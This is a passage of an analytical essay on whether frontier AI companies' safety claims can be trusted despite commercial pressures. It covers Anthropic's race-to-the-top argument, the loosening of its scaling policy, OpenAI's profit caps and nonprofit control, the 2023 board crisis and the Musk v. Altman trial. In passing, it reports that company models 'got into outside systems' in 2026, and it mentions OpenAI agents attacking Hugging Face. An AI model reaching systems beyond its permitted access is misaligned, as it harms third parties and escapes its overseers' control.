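5. Frontier models need revenue and investors. In the constitution that describes how Claude should behave, Anthropic writes that "commercial success allows us to do research on frontier models".

The conclusion is that commercial success serves safety. Even if every premise is true, this holds only for the success a company needs to stay near the frontier. That amount has no obvious limit, because it rises whenever a rival spends more. But Anthropic was advertising a $30 trillion market before its IPO, as Karpf noted, and it is hard to see that as the minimum a safety project needs.

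### Is powerful AI coming anyway?

Powerful AI became harder to stop partly because people who thought it was inevitable started companies to build it, and each company gave later founders another competitor to worry about. DeepMind's founders were already worried about superintelligence in 2010, and Google bought their company in 2014. Altman, Musk and others founded OpenAI in 2015 so that Google would not be alone in developing powerful AI. Anthropic's founders then left OpenAI, and former employees told Nolan the main reason was that the founders felt OpenAI's leaders weren't taking safety seriously enough.

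Holding back has not stopped the race. Anthropic had a working version of Claude in the summer of 2022 and did not release it, partly for fear of speeding up the competition. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November, and the competition sped up anyway. *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026) reports that by October 2026 Anthropic was saying that a Chinese model, GLM-5.3, nearly matched its own model, Mythos, at exploiting security flaws. If Anthropic closed tomorrow, someone else would probably match its best model within months.

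But Amodei evidently thinks months are valuable, since he wants Congress to impose a waiting period of only 60 to 90 days. A company that makes powerful AI arrive three months sooner takes away about as much time as that rule would provide.

Whether a careful company makes the world safer by joining the race depends on numbers nobody knows. Suppose that a careless company will lead if the careful one stays out, creating a 20% chance of catastrophe. If the careful company joins, it has an even chance of leading, which would lower the risk to 14%, so the average risk falls to 17%. But an extra competitor also makes everyone hurry. If haste adds 4 percentage points whoever leads, the average becomes 21%, 1 point higher than if the careful company had stayed out. To lower the overall risk, it would also have to persuade its rivals to be careful enough to cut the risk by more than 2 points when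 one of them leads.

The example also assumes that care makes a real difference. Mowshowitz thinks opinions of Anthropic depend largely on this. He writes that the company looks great if the problems are hard but within reach of its methods, but that "things look rather grim for everyone" if they go well beyond those methods. METR attributed the low risk from Anthropic's July models mainly to their limited abilities, which suggests that Anthropic's care had not yet been tested very hard. If nobody knows how to control a superintelligence, a careful builder may do little better than a careless one and has much less reason to join the race.

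### Who can say that Anthropic is more careful?

The founders of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic all seem to have believed that they would be more careful than whoever else might lead the field. They can't all have been right, so a founder's sincere belief that their company is careful is weak evidence that it is.

Anthropic does well when outsiders compare what companies publish, but a company can describe its risks fully without reducing them much. Comparing accidents doesn't show which company is more careful either, because models from both Anthropic and OpenAI got into outside systems in 2026. Fortune (2026) reported that Coxon, who has worked at both companies, thinks they care more about beating each other and their foreign competitors than about safety. An evaluator with the same access to every leading developer could make a better comparison, and METR's pilot with four companies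 was a start.

Even if Anthropic began as the most careful company, raising money might have changed it. Its founders and a trust hold most of the votes, so investors can't order it to hurry, but they can decline to provide more money. The company has also promised to buy some $800 billion of computing power, which it will presumably have to pay for even during a pause. Growth has changed who works there. Most of the early staff came from the AI safety community, Nolan writes, but the company now employs more than 5,000 people, and her sources said it had at times struggled to keep its safety-conscious culture.

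Anthropic's need for investors gives it a reason to become less careful over time, so its record in 2021 can't establish how careful it is now. This doesn't prove that it has become less careful. A richer company can also afford more safety researchers, and investors may prefer a company that avoids disasters.

### The race to the top

Anthropic can also make the world safer without building the most powerful AI itself, by showing that careful methods are affordable, so that customers, staff and governments expect them from every AI company. Amodei calls this the "race to the top". He defended it in October in a reply to Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, an advocacy group, who had listed nine reasons he doubted the company. Amodei wrote that he had repeatedly learned that such strategies are "hugely more effective if the company practicing them is at the frontier".

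The best evidence for this argument is Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its voluntary rules for managing catastrophic risk. Anthropic was the first company to publish such a framework, in September 2023. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* (Williams and Freund) reports that 11 other companies have since adopted similar ones, and that the frameworks became a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union. *Dario Is Right* (Grech, 2026) recounts that when Amodei proposed embedded evaluators in September 2026, Altman wrote within hours that "we will do the same".

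If Anthropic's example produced even half of this, that is a considerable achievement for a young company. But governments also pushed for safety policies. Britain asked developers to publish theirs before its AI summit in November 2023, and 16 companies promised frameworks at the next summit, in Seoul. The evaluators who later became METR had also helped develop the idea of such frameworks.

The timing also weakens the claim that influence depends on commercial success. Anthropic's policy, its most widely copied safety practice, dates from September 2023, when OpenAI had the best model and Anthropic was a much smaller business, in second place at best. That is evidence against Anthropic's more recent remark, included in Calvin's list, that "you can't do safety from second place".

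Other companies sometimes set the example for Anthropic. OpenAI paused some training in August 2026. Anthropic had suggested that its own guardrails made such a pause unnecessary, but by early September it had announced one too. Fortune (2026) reported then that both companies would have METR review their incidents. Competitors can apparently push each other towards caution without one especially careful company in the lead.

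Companies can also follow each other in weakening their commitments. Williams and Freund worry that other developers will cite Anthropic's weaker promises as an excuse for weakening their own. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #69* describes a vicious cycle in which looser commitments speed up development, which then gives companies a reason to loosen them further.

### When every step has a safety reason

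The argument makes a company's behaviour hard to interpret. Anthropic can say that releasing a model keeps it at the frontier, where it has influence, and that holding one back shows caution. It can also say that raising money pays for safety research and that buying chips keeps less careful companies from getting ahead. A company that cared only about money could do the same things and give the same reasons, so an observer can't tell the two kinds of company apart by what they do.

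Critics' claims can be just as hard to refute. Amodei answered Calvin with nine decisions that he said had cost Anthropic money, including strict biological safeguards that rivals use as a selling point against it. He also said that Anthropic had its Mythos-class models in February but did not make them generally available until June, and had "likely sacrificed a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". According to Mowshowitz, Amodei acknowledged that someone could suggest an ulterior motive for each decision. Mowshowitz doubted that any of them was a scheme but thought that in several cases other considerations had forced the company to act as it did.

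On 30 November Anthropic announced that it would delay its next model by six weeks to strengthen safeguards against unauthorised hacking. Amodei said he might extend the delay "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January" (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). Anthropic's shares jumped on the news (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*). The rise is some evidence that investors don't always punish caution, but it makes the delay a poor test of whether Anthropic would accept a loss for safety, even if Amodei expected the shares to fall.

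A better test would be a promise to stop under conditions that outsiders can check, made before anyone knows how much the company would lose by stopping. If those conditions arise when a rival is close behind, a company using safety as a pretext would be unlikely to stop. Changing the promise just before it applies would be a bad sign, although the company might have learned that the original promise was foolish.

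### How the promises changed

Anthropic and OpenAI both made promises of this kind in 2023. Anthropic called its policy "a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards, and at first made an exception only for an extreme emergency. In December OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework, a system for rating models' dangers from low to critical. OpenAI promised to release only models rated medium or lower with safeguards in place, and to stop developing any still rated critical.

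The table lists the main changes that loosened or redefined these promises. The details for Anthropic come from Williams and Freund and from the change logs in the February and July versions of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026).

| Date | Company | Change | Company's reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 October 2024 | Anthropic | Allows six months of improvements to a model between full assessments, up from three | Frequent testing left too little time to improve the tests |
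| 31 March 2025 | Anthropic | Drops a promise to define the next level's tests before building models at the current level | The promise added needless complexity |
| 15 April 2025 | OpenAI | May relax its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards | A rival's release could change the overall risk |
| 14 May 2025 | Anthropic | Stops requiring protection against sophisticated insiders at its current security level | Few employees could steal a model, and misuse by many users was likelier |
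| 24 February 2026 | Anthropic | Drops the promise to pause regardless of competitors | Careless companies would set the pace if careful ones stopped |
| 8 July 2026 | Anthropic | Redefines its threshold for automated AI research | The threshold had proved hard to define |

Each reason is plausible, but the timing in 2025 looks bad. On 22 May, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, the first model for which it turned on its stricter "ASL-3" protections. It had dropped the promise about defining tests 52 days before the release and narrowed the security requirement eight days before. A company acting in good faith might also discover a rule's flaws only when it first has to apply the rule. But outsiders most need the rule to stay the same at that point, because that is when breaking it would save the company the most money.

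Anthropic kept the main promise that year. It turned on the ASL-3 protections, which took a great deal of work, although it had not established that Opus 4 needed them. Williams and Freund say the company has not lowered any protection already in place. It has, however, weakened its promises about stronger protections for future models.

Removing the promise to pause was the largest change. In a *TIME* interview quoted by Futurism, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, said that it "wouldn't actually help anyone for us to stop training AI models" while competitors raced ahead. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, who thinks Anthropic has always worried too much about distant catastrophes, saw a commercial motive. In remarks republished by the institute, she said the company was dropping a "veneer of safety" to show that it was "open for business".

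Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewriting of the policy, pointed out that Anthropic had always been able to revise it. But in Karnofsky (2026), *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, he accepted that people could easily have thought the company was making a commitment it couldn't back out of. Since October 2024, a footnote had let Anthropic relax its safeguards if another developer was about to pass the same threshold without equivalent safeguards. Williams and Freund say the company failed to correct people who thought the promise was firmer than the footnote made it.

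Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but later accepted most of it. They thought it better to admit that a promise was unrealistic than to leave it in place and break it later. They also report Anthropic's argument that the old policy gave it a reason to fool itself about whether a model had crossed a threshold, since declaring that it had could trigger huge costs or even a pause. Any promise to stop has this weakness, but Anthropic could also have addressed it by letting an outsider make that decision.

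For models that can dramatically speed up AI research, the new policy still commits Anthropic to delay if it has a clear lead, or if there is strong evidence that every competitor close to such a model has strong safety measures. But Anthropic justified the new policy by describing a close race in which some competitors are careless, and neither commitment applies in such a race. In April the company added that it might pause in other cases too, and in the July version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* it wrote that it would "strongly consider" doing so.

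The November delay suggests that Anthropic meant this. It also weakens Kaplan's reason for dropping the promise, since the company held back a model for six weeks on its own and its share price rose, though a year's delay might be harder to withstand. But Amodei has not said what would satisfy him in January, and without a firm condition, outsiders can't tell when Anthropic should have paused and didn't.

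OpenAI has come closer to keeping a promise to stop. In its April 2025 framework, it said it would halt development of a model with critical hacking ability until it had worked out adequate safeguards. In August 2026, it slowed the release of Astra and paused reinforcement learning, which kept to at least part of that plan, although its agents' attack on Hugging Face had given it another reason to pause.

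Anthropic now also sets public goals with dates. In February it aimed to develop, by 1 January 2027, an internal method at least as good as its paid outside testers at finding holes in its biological safeguards. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that the company finished this in October, nearly three months early. It has also promised a policy framework on the pace of AI development by 15 January, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026). Meeting such goals is good evidence that the company does safety work it has announced, but much weaker evidence that it would give up a large sale, because neither goal requires it to.

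### The MisAnthropic Statement

On 18 November, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, organised *The MisAnthropic Statement*, a public attack on the company's reputation for care. Its signatories object that Anthropic is racing to be first to build self-improving AI, although the company itself warns that people could lose control of it or a few could use it to gain too much power. They accuse the company of using "safety branding" to attract investors, staff and the public while it "quietly weakened its safety pledges and lobbied for self-serving regulation". They conclude that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company" and urge people to reject its "reckless attempt to amass power in the name of the greater good".

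About 430 people had signed by the next evening, according to *Pünktlich zum Börsenstart* (Frank, 2026). They included Nate Soares, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and Holly Elmore of PauseAI US. Both think superintelligence could kill everyone. Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to build AI as fast as possible, also signed, as did the psychologist Steven Pinker, who has argued for years that fears of an AI takeover are misguided, and Thomas Wolf of Hugging Face, which distributes models that anyone can download.

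Some of the accusations are stronger than others. Anthropic did weaken its promises, but "quietly" is the wrong word for the February change, which it announced and defended at length. The word better fits the smaller changes of 2025. The leaked draft bill gives some support to the charge about regulation. The company's argument requires only that Anthropic be safer than its competitors, which could be true even if it is not safe.

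Anthropic defended itself with the race-to-the-top argument; a spokesperson told Nolan, for her November article on the company's split with the safety movement, that it had sought to make safety "something on which AI companies compete" and remained true to its vision. In October, Amodei had answered similar complaints from Calvin by defending the changes to the safety policy as necessary for flexibility. Neither reply would satisfy someone who objects to AI companies competing at all.

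Many of Anthropic's current critics once supported it. Nolan writes that for most of its history the company counted AI safety researchers and policy experts among its closest allies, and that some prominent ones broke with it openly only as the IPO approached. In *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals*, Soares (posting as So8res, 2026) is unsure whether it is ever right to build a dangerous technology because others would do it less safely. But he thinks anyone who tries has an even greater duty to do everything possible to change the circumstances that made it seem necessary. By that standard, Anthropic's efforts to get a strong law passed matter more than its place in the race. In *Anthropic delenda est*, Elmore goes further, objecting that the company has spread a premature belief that superintelligence can be built safely as long as Anthropic builds it.

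Agreement among people who usually disagree can be stronger evidence than agreement among friends, but some of these people's reasons conflict. If AI is likely to escape control, Verdon is wrong to want it built as fast as possible, and if it isn't, Soares loses his main objection to Anthropic. They do share a fear of concentrated power. *‘Not a safe AI company’* (Constantin, 2026) reported that Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, said they disagreed about nearly everything else but all saw a threat in any firm that "convinces itself its own dominance is the greater good".

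The 430 signatures are therefore very little evidence of how dangerous AI is, and nobody can count them for or against Amodei's warnings. They concern Anthropic's claim to be fit, which a person can reject whether or not she believes the warnings. Hendrycks and Amodei both signed a one-sentence statement, published by Hendrycks's organisation in May 2023, that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority.

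## Profit caps, nonprofit control and the OpenAI trial

A company can rewrite a safety promise whenever its directors agree to, as Anthropic and OpenAI both have. It is harder to change who owns the company and who can dismiss its directors. The founders of both companies tried to arrange ownership and control so that investors could not push the companies into risking other people's lives. If these arrangements work, they give outsiders a reason to trust what the companies say about danger without having to rely on the character of whoever is in charge.

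An arrangement could help separate a company's safety claims from its commercial motives by reducing what insiders gain from a false claim, or by giving someone who has nothing to gain enough power and information to stop insiders from making one.

### The hundredfold cap

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit funded by donations. By 2019 it expected to need billions of dollars for computing power and staff, far more than donors were giving. That March, OpenAI (2019) announced a "capped-profit" company under the nonprofit's control. Investors could earn up to a fixed multiple of their investment, which was 100 for the first investors. Employees' returns were also capped, and the nonprofit would own everything above the caps.

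Someone who invested $10 million could therefore receive at most $1 billion. As TechCrunch pointed out at the time, the cap would not apply until the investment had earned that much. If it earned $5 billion, the nonprofit would get $4 billion, but if it earned $900 million, the investor would keep it all.

Below the cap, an investor has the same incentives as any other shareholder. Suppose OpenAI can release a new model now or spend a year testing it. Testing would make the $10 million stake worth $300 million for certain. Releasing the model now is equally likely to make the stake worth $800 million or to cause a disaster that makes it worthless, for an average of $400 million. An investor who cares only about the average will want OpenAI to release the model now, with or without the cap.

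If every sum were ten times larger, testing would earn $3 billion, of which the investor could keep $1 billion. Releasing now might earn $8 billion, but she could still keep only $1 billion, and half the time she would get nothing. She would average $500 million from releasing now and $1 billion from testing, so she would prefer testing. The cap makes investors cautious once a cautious plan would earn enough to reach it, and has no effect on them before then.

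OpenAI designed the cap mainly to address who would own the proceeds if AI came to produce much of the world's wealth. In 2019, few investors can have expected to reach the limit of 100 times their investment. Later investors negotiated their own caps, and according to the online post *Info on OpenAI's "profit cap"*, Altman said in 2021 that these were in "single digits now".

Lower caps take effect much sooner. If someone invested in January 2023, when OpenAI was worth $29 billion, with a cap of nine times the investment, the cap would have taken effect once the company was worth about $260 billion, or somewhat more after allowing for new shares. If a first-round investor bought in at a valuation of $3 billion, her hundredfold cap would have taken effect at $300 billion. OpenAI reached that valuation in April 2025, four months after it proposed abolishing the caps.

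OpenAI had also begun loosening the original cap before that. *The Economist* reported in 2023 that the cap would rise by 20% a year from 2025, which would raise a cap of 100 to about 620 within ten years.

For most of its life, the cap gave outsiders little reason to believe OpenAI's reassurances, because people at the company stood to gain about as much from being believed as people at any start-up. Other rules from 2019 probably gave outsiders more reason. Only a minority of the nonprofit's directors could hold a financial stake in the company, and those who did could not vote on decisions in which investors' interests might conflict with the mission, so only directors without a stake made those decisions.

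### Five days in November 2023

On 17 November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Altman as chief executive. Four of its six members made the decision: Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist; Adam D'Angelo, who ran the website Quora; Tasha McCauley, an entrepreneur; and Helen Toner, who worked on AI policy at a university research centre. They announced that Altman had not been "consistently candid in his communications" with them, but gave no examples.

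By OpenAI's design, investors had no vote on Altman's dismissal. Microsoft, by far the largest investor, received little notice. But by the following Wednesday Altman was chief executive again, and three of the four directors who had dismissed him were leaving the board.

The board could dismiss Altman, but it couldn't make anyone work for the company without him. On the Monday after his dismissal, Microsoft offered Altman and Greg Brockman a new research team to lead, and 745 of OpenAI's 770 employees signed a letter threatening to resign unless the board resigned. Sutskever signed it too. Many of the staff were loyal to Altman or angry that nobody would explain the decision. They also had money at stake, because investors were about to buy employees' shares at a price that valued OpenAI at $86 billion, and the crisis put that sale in doubt.

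If the employees had left, the board would have controlled an almost empty company. Microsoft, which already supplied OpenAI's computers, would have carried on much the same research with no profit cap and no nonprofit controlling it. In their letter, the employees complained that the board had told executives that destroying the company could be "consistent with the mission". That might be true in some crises, but in this one the work would have continued at Microsoft, so even a director who cared only about the mission had a good reason to give in.

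The evidence is mixed for the common account that safety lost to money in Sam Altman's firing and reinstatement. Emmett Shear, who was chief executive for a few days before Altman returned, denied that the board had acted over a disagreement about safety. Helen Toner, one of the directors who removed Altman, said in May 2024 that he had withheld information, including about the release of ChatGPT, and had given the board "inaccurate information about the small number of formal safety processes" at the company. OpenAI hired a law firm to investigate and announced in March 2024 that Altman's behaviour "did not mandate removal", but it released no written report.

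If Toner is right, the directors had the power to act on a false safety statement but lacked the information to recognise one, because they relied on the chief executive to tell them what the company was doing. Directors in that position cannot vouch for the company to the public, even if they are disinterested.

Everyone at a frontier developer has also known since 2023 that a board can lose to a popular chief executive within a week. A future board might do better if it had an explanation ready and a successor the staff would accept. Still, outsiders have less reason to rely on a board's legal power to dismiss a chief executive than they did before 2023.

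### OpenAI since 2025

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed turning the capped-profit company into a public benefit corporation and releasing it from the nonprofit's control. Former employees and others asked the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities in those states, to intervene. In May 2025 OpenAI agreed to leave the nonprofit in charge, and on 28 October it completed a revised version of the plan.

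Under the new arrangement, described in OpenAI's *Our structure*, the nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation. It appoints every director of the new corporation, OpenAI Group, and can replace them at any time. The Foundation received 26% of the shares, then worth about $130 billion. Microsoft held roughly 27%, and employees and other investors held the rest. By late 2026 the Foundation's stake had shrunk to about 22.5% and Microsoft's to 23.3%. At the March 2026 valuation of $852 billion, the Foundation's shares were worth about $190 billion. This is consistent with the "roughly $200 billion in assets" that one of OpenAI's lawyers mentioned in court, according to KTVU's *Live updates*.

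The caps are gone, and every shareholder, including the Foundation, now gains in proportion to the company's value. Under the old rules, the nonprofit's largest gains would come only after investors had reached their caps, so it had less reason to care whether OpenAI did fairly well or very well. Now each extra $100 billion of value makes it about $22 billion richer. It also holds a warrant, a right to further shares, which pays out if the share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years. The company was worth about $500 billion at the start, so it would have to be worth roughly $5 trillion by then.

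The Foundation spends its money on charitable work, so its directors don't personally keep these gains. But a director may strongly want to use $200 billion to cure diseases, and the organisation that is supposed to restrain OpenAI now has a commercial motive of its own.

Becoming a public benefit corporation does little to offset this. Delaware law lets the company's directors decide how much weight to give its public purpose, and a court will accept almost any balance that informed and disinterested directors could sensibly choose. Members of the public cannot sue over that balance, but shareholders can if they own at least 2% of the shares or, in a listed company, $2 million worth if that is less.

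Benefit corporation status is most useful to directors who already want to be careful, because it gives them an answer to shareholders who complain about lost profit. A company can also drop the status. CNBC reported in 2025 that Musk's AI company, xAI, had done so in 2024, while Musk was fighting OpenAI over OpenAI's duty to the public.

The attorneys general asked for stricter terms. In return for their not opposing the change, OpenAI agreed that its directors would consider only the mission, and not shareholders' financial interests, when deciding questions of safety and security. The Foundation's safety and security committee can require extra precautions or stop a release, even when the release falls within the company's own risk thresholds. The committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, attends OpenAI Group's board without a vote, and a second Foundation director was due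 to give up their vote there within a year. OpenAI must also notify the attorneys general before making major changes to how it is run.

OpenAI's directors must consider only the mission, and not money, when they decide questions of safety. This rule is the most direct attempt yet to separate an AI company's safety judgements from its commercial motives. Anthropic's directors, by contrast, have to weigh financial interests against safety risks.

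Nobody can see whether they have done so. The rule also applies only after someone has decided that a question is about safety. Whether OpenAI releases a model in September or November, for example, would affect both safety and revenue, and a director worried about revenue may sincerely come to think of it as a matter of scheduling.

The overlap between the two boards makes independent oversight harder. As of April 2026, all but one of the Foundation's directors, including Altman, also sat on OpenAI Group's board, so when the Foundation supervises the company, most of its directors are supervising themselves. But they may be harder to mislead than the 2023 directors were, because the Foundation's board now includes Paul Christiano, a well-known alignment researcher who used to work at OpenAI and can tell a good safety test from a bad one.

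A reassurance from OpenAI deserves somewhat more trust if the committee has examined the model and could have stopped its release. It would deserve still more if the committee published its findings, or even just a list of the releases it had delayed. When OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026, the company's own researchers had raised the concerns. Outsiders can't easily tell whether the committee has ever overruled an executive. The structure also hasn't had to withstand complaints from public shareholders, because Altman has put off OpenAI's share sale until 2027.

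### Who controls Anthropic

Anthropic's founders first organised the company as a public benefit corporation and then added the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Under the original plan, the trust would elect a growing number of directors over time (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, 2023). When the company went public, it added a special kind of share for the founders, bringing the number of kinds to five. Lichtenberg's *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (2026) describes most of them, and the prospectus covers the rest.

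| Class | Main holders | Votes | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public and the founders, among others | One per share, but never more than 49.9% of general votes in total | Yes |
| N | Business partners such as Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires | Yes |
| F | A company owned by seven co-founders (one share) | 50.1% of general votes | No |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust (one share) | Elects a majority of the board | No |
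| E | Employees other than the co-founders | A few specified matters | No |

*Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) reports that the trust elects four of the seven directors, though it needs a further approval for one of them. The founders control the general vote, which elects the other three. The trust has five seats, and in October it had four trustees: Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative; Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, the former chairman of the Federal Reserve; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist. Trustees serve renewable one-year terms and choose new trustees. Anthropic says in its prospectus that it intends trustees to have no financial interest in the company.

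The four directors chosen by the trust could outvote the other three and dismiss Amodei. The trust therefore has roughly the power OpenAI's board had in 2023, and may face the same difficulties.

The trustees may not know enough to use their power. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that the filing gives them no authority over strategy or daily management. They can give advice, but they act mainly by choosing directors, who rely on executives for much of what they know. Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like a body for good governance rather than for AI safety. Its current members are experts in health, security, economics and physics, and none has made a career in AI alignment. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano was one of its first members, but he left in 2024 and now sits on the board of Anthropic's main competitor.

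The staff could also take the founders' side. Mowshowitz reads the filing as allowing the founders and employees to overrule the trust if they act together. OpenAI's employees had to threaten to resign to get their way, whereas Anthropic's employees could vote, provided the founders agreed with them. The employees would have strong reasons to overrule the trust in any dispute that was lowering the share price, since so much of their wealth depends on it.

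Large investors might also apply pressure, even without votes. After the offering, Amazon owned 14.6% of Anthropic and Google 13.4%, in shares that carry no general vote. Microsoft had no vote on Altman's dismissal, but it affected the outcome by offering people jobs. Zinner notes that Anthropic's suppliers have contractual rights over when it can draw on some of its financing and what happens if it fails to pay rent. Nothing suggests that a supplier has used these rights to influence a safety decision, but Anthropic needs so much computing power that it would find such pressure hard to ignore.

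The founders' share protects the company from its ordinary shareholders. An investor who is angry about a delayed model can sell her shares, but she can't vote the founders out, and Anthropic can issue any number of new shares without reducing the founders' 50.1%. The seven founders decide by majority, so any four of them control the vote, as Wise (2026) observed in *Anthropic IPO Live*. If they can't reach a majority, the share's votes are split in the same proportions as the public's. The share disappears when fewer than three of the seven have remained in the founders' company for 90 days. The trust's power doesn't expire this way, and Mowshowitz expects the trust to run Anthropic once enough founders have left.

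Founders of technology companies often keep control when they sell shares, but they usually also own a large part of the company. *The Governance of Dual Class Firms* (2026) puts Musk's holding in SpaceX at about 42% of the financial claims and more than 80% of the votes. Anthropic's seven founders each had about 240 million ordinary shares, together roughly a tenth of the company, and each has pledged to give away 80%. If a delay made Anthropic worth $10 billion less, the seven would together lose about $1 billion now, or about $200 million after giving the shares away. Most of the loss would fall on other people, which makes it easier for the founders to be cautious.

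They would also gain less than most founders from exaggerating. (Someone who plans to give away billions may still care a good deal how many billions there are.)

This independence makes the founders' reassurances more believable and their warnings less so. In the invented example of three companies, a developer with nothing to gain or lose was easier to trust when it stayed silent about danger than one that public alarm would hurt. But its warnings were weaker evidence, because it gave up nothing by making them. Similarly, if shareholders can't punish Anthropic's founders for alarming the public, an outsider has more reason to believe their reassurances, but less reason to assume they would admit to a danger only if it was real.

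The founders' share can't ensure that anyone checks those reassurances, though. It gives power to the same people who make them, and it doesn't weaken their wish to beat OpenAI. The trust could help more, since the trustees have no shares, but so far outsiders mainly hear from Anthropic's executives. If the trustees published their own opinion of the next risk report, including any criticisms, readers could use that independent opinion to judge the models as well as the company.

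In a paper described by Fortune (2026), Jesse Fried and Idan Reiter of Harvard Law School counted only three companies that had ever let the guardians of a mission override investors. They are OpenAI, Anthropic and the ice-cream maker Ben & Jerry's, which ended up in a long and bitter fight with its owner, Unilever.

### Musk v. Altman

In the spring of 2026 a federal court in Oakland heard Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, which involved the company's mission, its money and its fears about AI. Musk had provided most of OpenAI's early funding, left its board in 2018 and launched xAI in 2023. He sued in 2024, accusing Altman and Brockman of turning a charity into a business and enriching themselves. He asked the court to send as much as $150 billion to charity, undo the restructuring and remove Altman. OpenAI replied that he was trying to cripple a competitor.

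Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers tried to keep the danger of AI out of the case. "This is not a trial on the safety risks of artificial intelligence," she told the lawyers before the jurors came in (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026, *Worries about AI's risks to humanity loom over the trial*).

This was legally sensible. The jurors had to consider whether Altman's and Brockman's dealings with Musk had created a charitable trust, meaning a legal duty to use his donations for a particular purpose, and whether the two men had broken it. Whether someone broke a promise about a technology doesn't depend on how dangerous the technology is, so a jury could in principle decide the case with no opinion on extinction. Evidence about extinction might also have frightened the jurors into punishing whichever side seemed more reckless.

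The dangers of AI kept coming up at the trial because the dispute was over OpenAI's mission, which its founders had described as developing powerful AI safely and for everyone's benefit. To explain why he had funded a nonprofit instead of starting another company, Musk almost had to say what he feared about AI. When a lawyer asked him to describe artificial general intelligence, he told the jury that AI would be smarter than any human as soon as the following year, and that he had "extreme concerns" about it.

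The judge's limits also applied to Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist whom Musk's lawyers had hired as an expert witness. He still listed a range of harms, from racial discrimination to chatbot users who become psychotic, and said that the winner-take-all race between companies was itself a threat to humanity. The Decoder (2026) reported that OpenAI's lawyers also pointed to competition, arguing that the company had to restructure to keep up with Google DeepMind. This is a version of the argument that a careful company must succeed commercially.

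A trial can be a good way to test a claim, but only if the two sides disagree about it, because each side pays people to find flaws in the other's evidence. Musk and Altman both sell AI, and both have said for years that it could be catastrophic. Each was presenting himself as the one who took this danger seriously, so neither had any reason to call a witness who thought it was small. Even if the judge had allowed a full debate about safety, the jurors would have heard only one side of it.

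With the jury out of the room, Gonzalez Rogers pointed out that despite the risks, Musk was "creating a company that is in the exact same space". That is a fair reason to wonder why he sued, but it has no bearing on whether the danger is real, and it doesn't show whether Altman broke a promise.

The trial did produce evidence about how far to trust Altman. Former directors testified that he had misled them, according to Fortune, and The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) wrote that the trial had hurt him even though OpenAI won, after witnesses called him dishonest. The witnesses testified under oath and OpenAI's lawyers could question them, so their accounts are better evidence than the anonymous ones that circulated in 2023. An outsider can use them to decide how much to trust Altman's reassurances without taking a view on Musk's legal claims.

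### A verdict about dates

On 18 May, after three weeks of testimony and two hours of deliberation, the nine jurors unanimously found that Musk had sued too late. Their verdict was only advisory, but the judge accepted it and dismissed his claims "as untimely" (Sharon Goldman, 2026, *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*). The judge also dismissed the claim that Microsoft had helped with the alleged breach.

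Musk had three years to bring his main claim. He filed the federal lawsuit on 5 August 2024, so events he knew about, or should have known about, before 5 August 2021 were too old to support it. By then OpenAI had set up the capped-profit company and accepted $1 billion from Microsoft. OpenAI's lawyer argued that any charitable trust had ended in September 2020, when Musk stopped contributing. According to The American Bazaar, the jurors concluded that any harm he suffered came before the cutoff dates for his claims.

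The verdict form shows that the jurors answered only the questions about timing. They did not decide whether a charitable trust had existed, whether Altman and Brockman had broken it or whether OpenAI had abandoned its mission. According to Daily Journal's *OpenAI verdict leaves bigger AI questions unresolved* (2026), the outcome avoided what could have been a landmark ruling on the last of these questions.

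Musk was therefore more or less right to complain that he had lost on a "calendar technicality". He was wrong to add that there was no question that Altman and Brockman had stolen a charity, because nobody had answered that question. Anyone who cites the verdict as proof that OpenAI stayed true to its mission makes the same mistake. The court kept the danger of AI out of its judgment mainly because the judgment was about dates.

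Musk said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. Washington Examiner's *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI* quotes him as saying that letting the decision stand would create "a precedent to loot charities". Appeals there often take more than a year. Gonzalez Rogers suggested that he would struggle, because when his time to sue ran out is a question of fact, and appeals courts seldom overturn such findings. Even if he won, the most likely result would be another trial, so a ruling on the mission is probably years away, if it ever comes.

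The attorneys general are in a better position than Musk to hold OpenAI to its purpose. They act for the public, so it doesn't matter what Musk knew in 2021. Earlier in the case, Musk had told the court that OpenAI might never get their approval to restructure, according to a filing OpenAI (2026) made shortly before the trial. By then OpenAI had agreed to terms with both of them that explicitly address safety.

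If the attorneys general suspected that OpenAI had released a dangerous model for revenue, they could ask a court to enforce the rule that directors consider only the mission when deciding safety questions. OpenAI might answer that the release was an ordinary business decision. The judge would then have to decide whether it was a safety question or a business one, which would be hard to do without hearing evidence about how dangerous the model was.

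## The interests of everyone else

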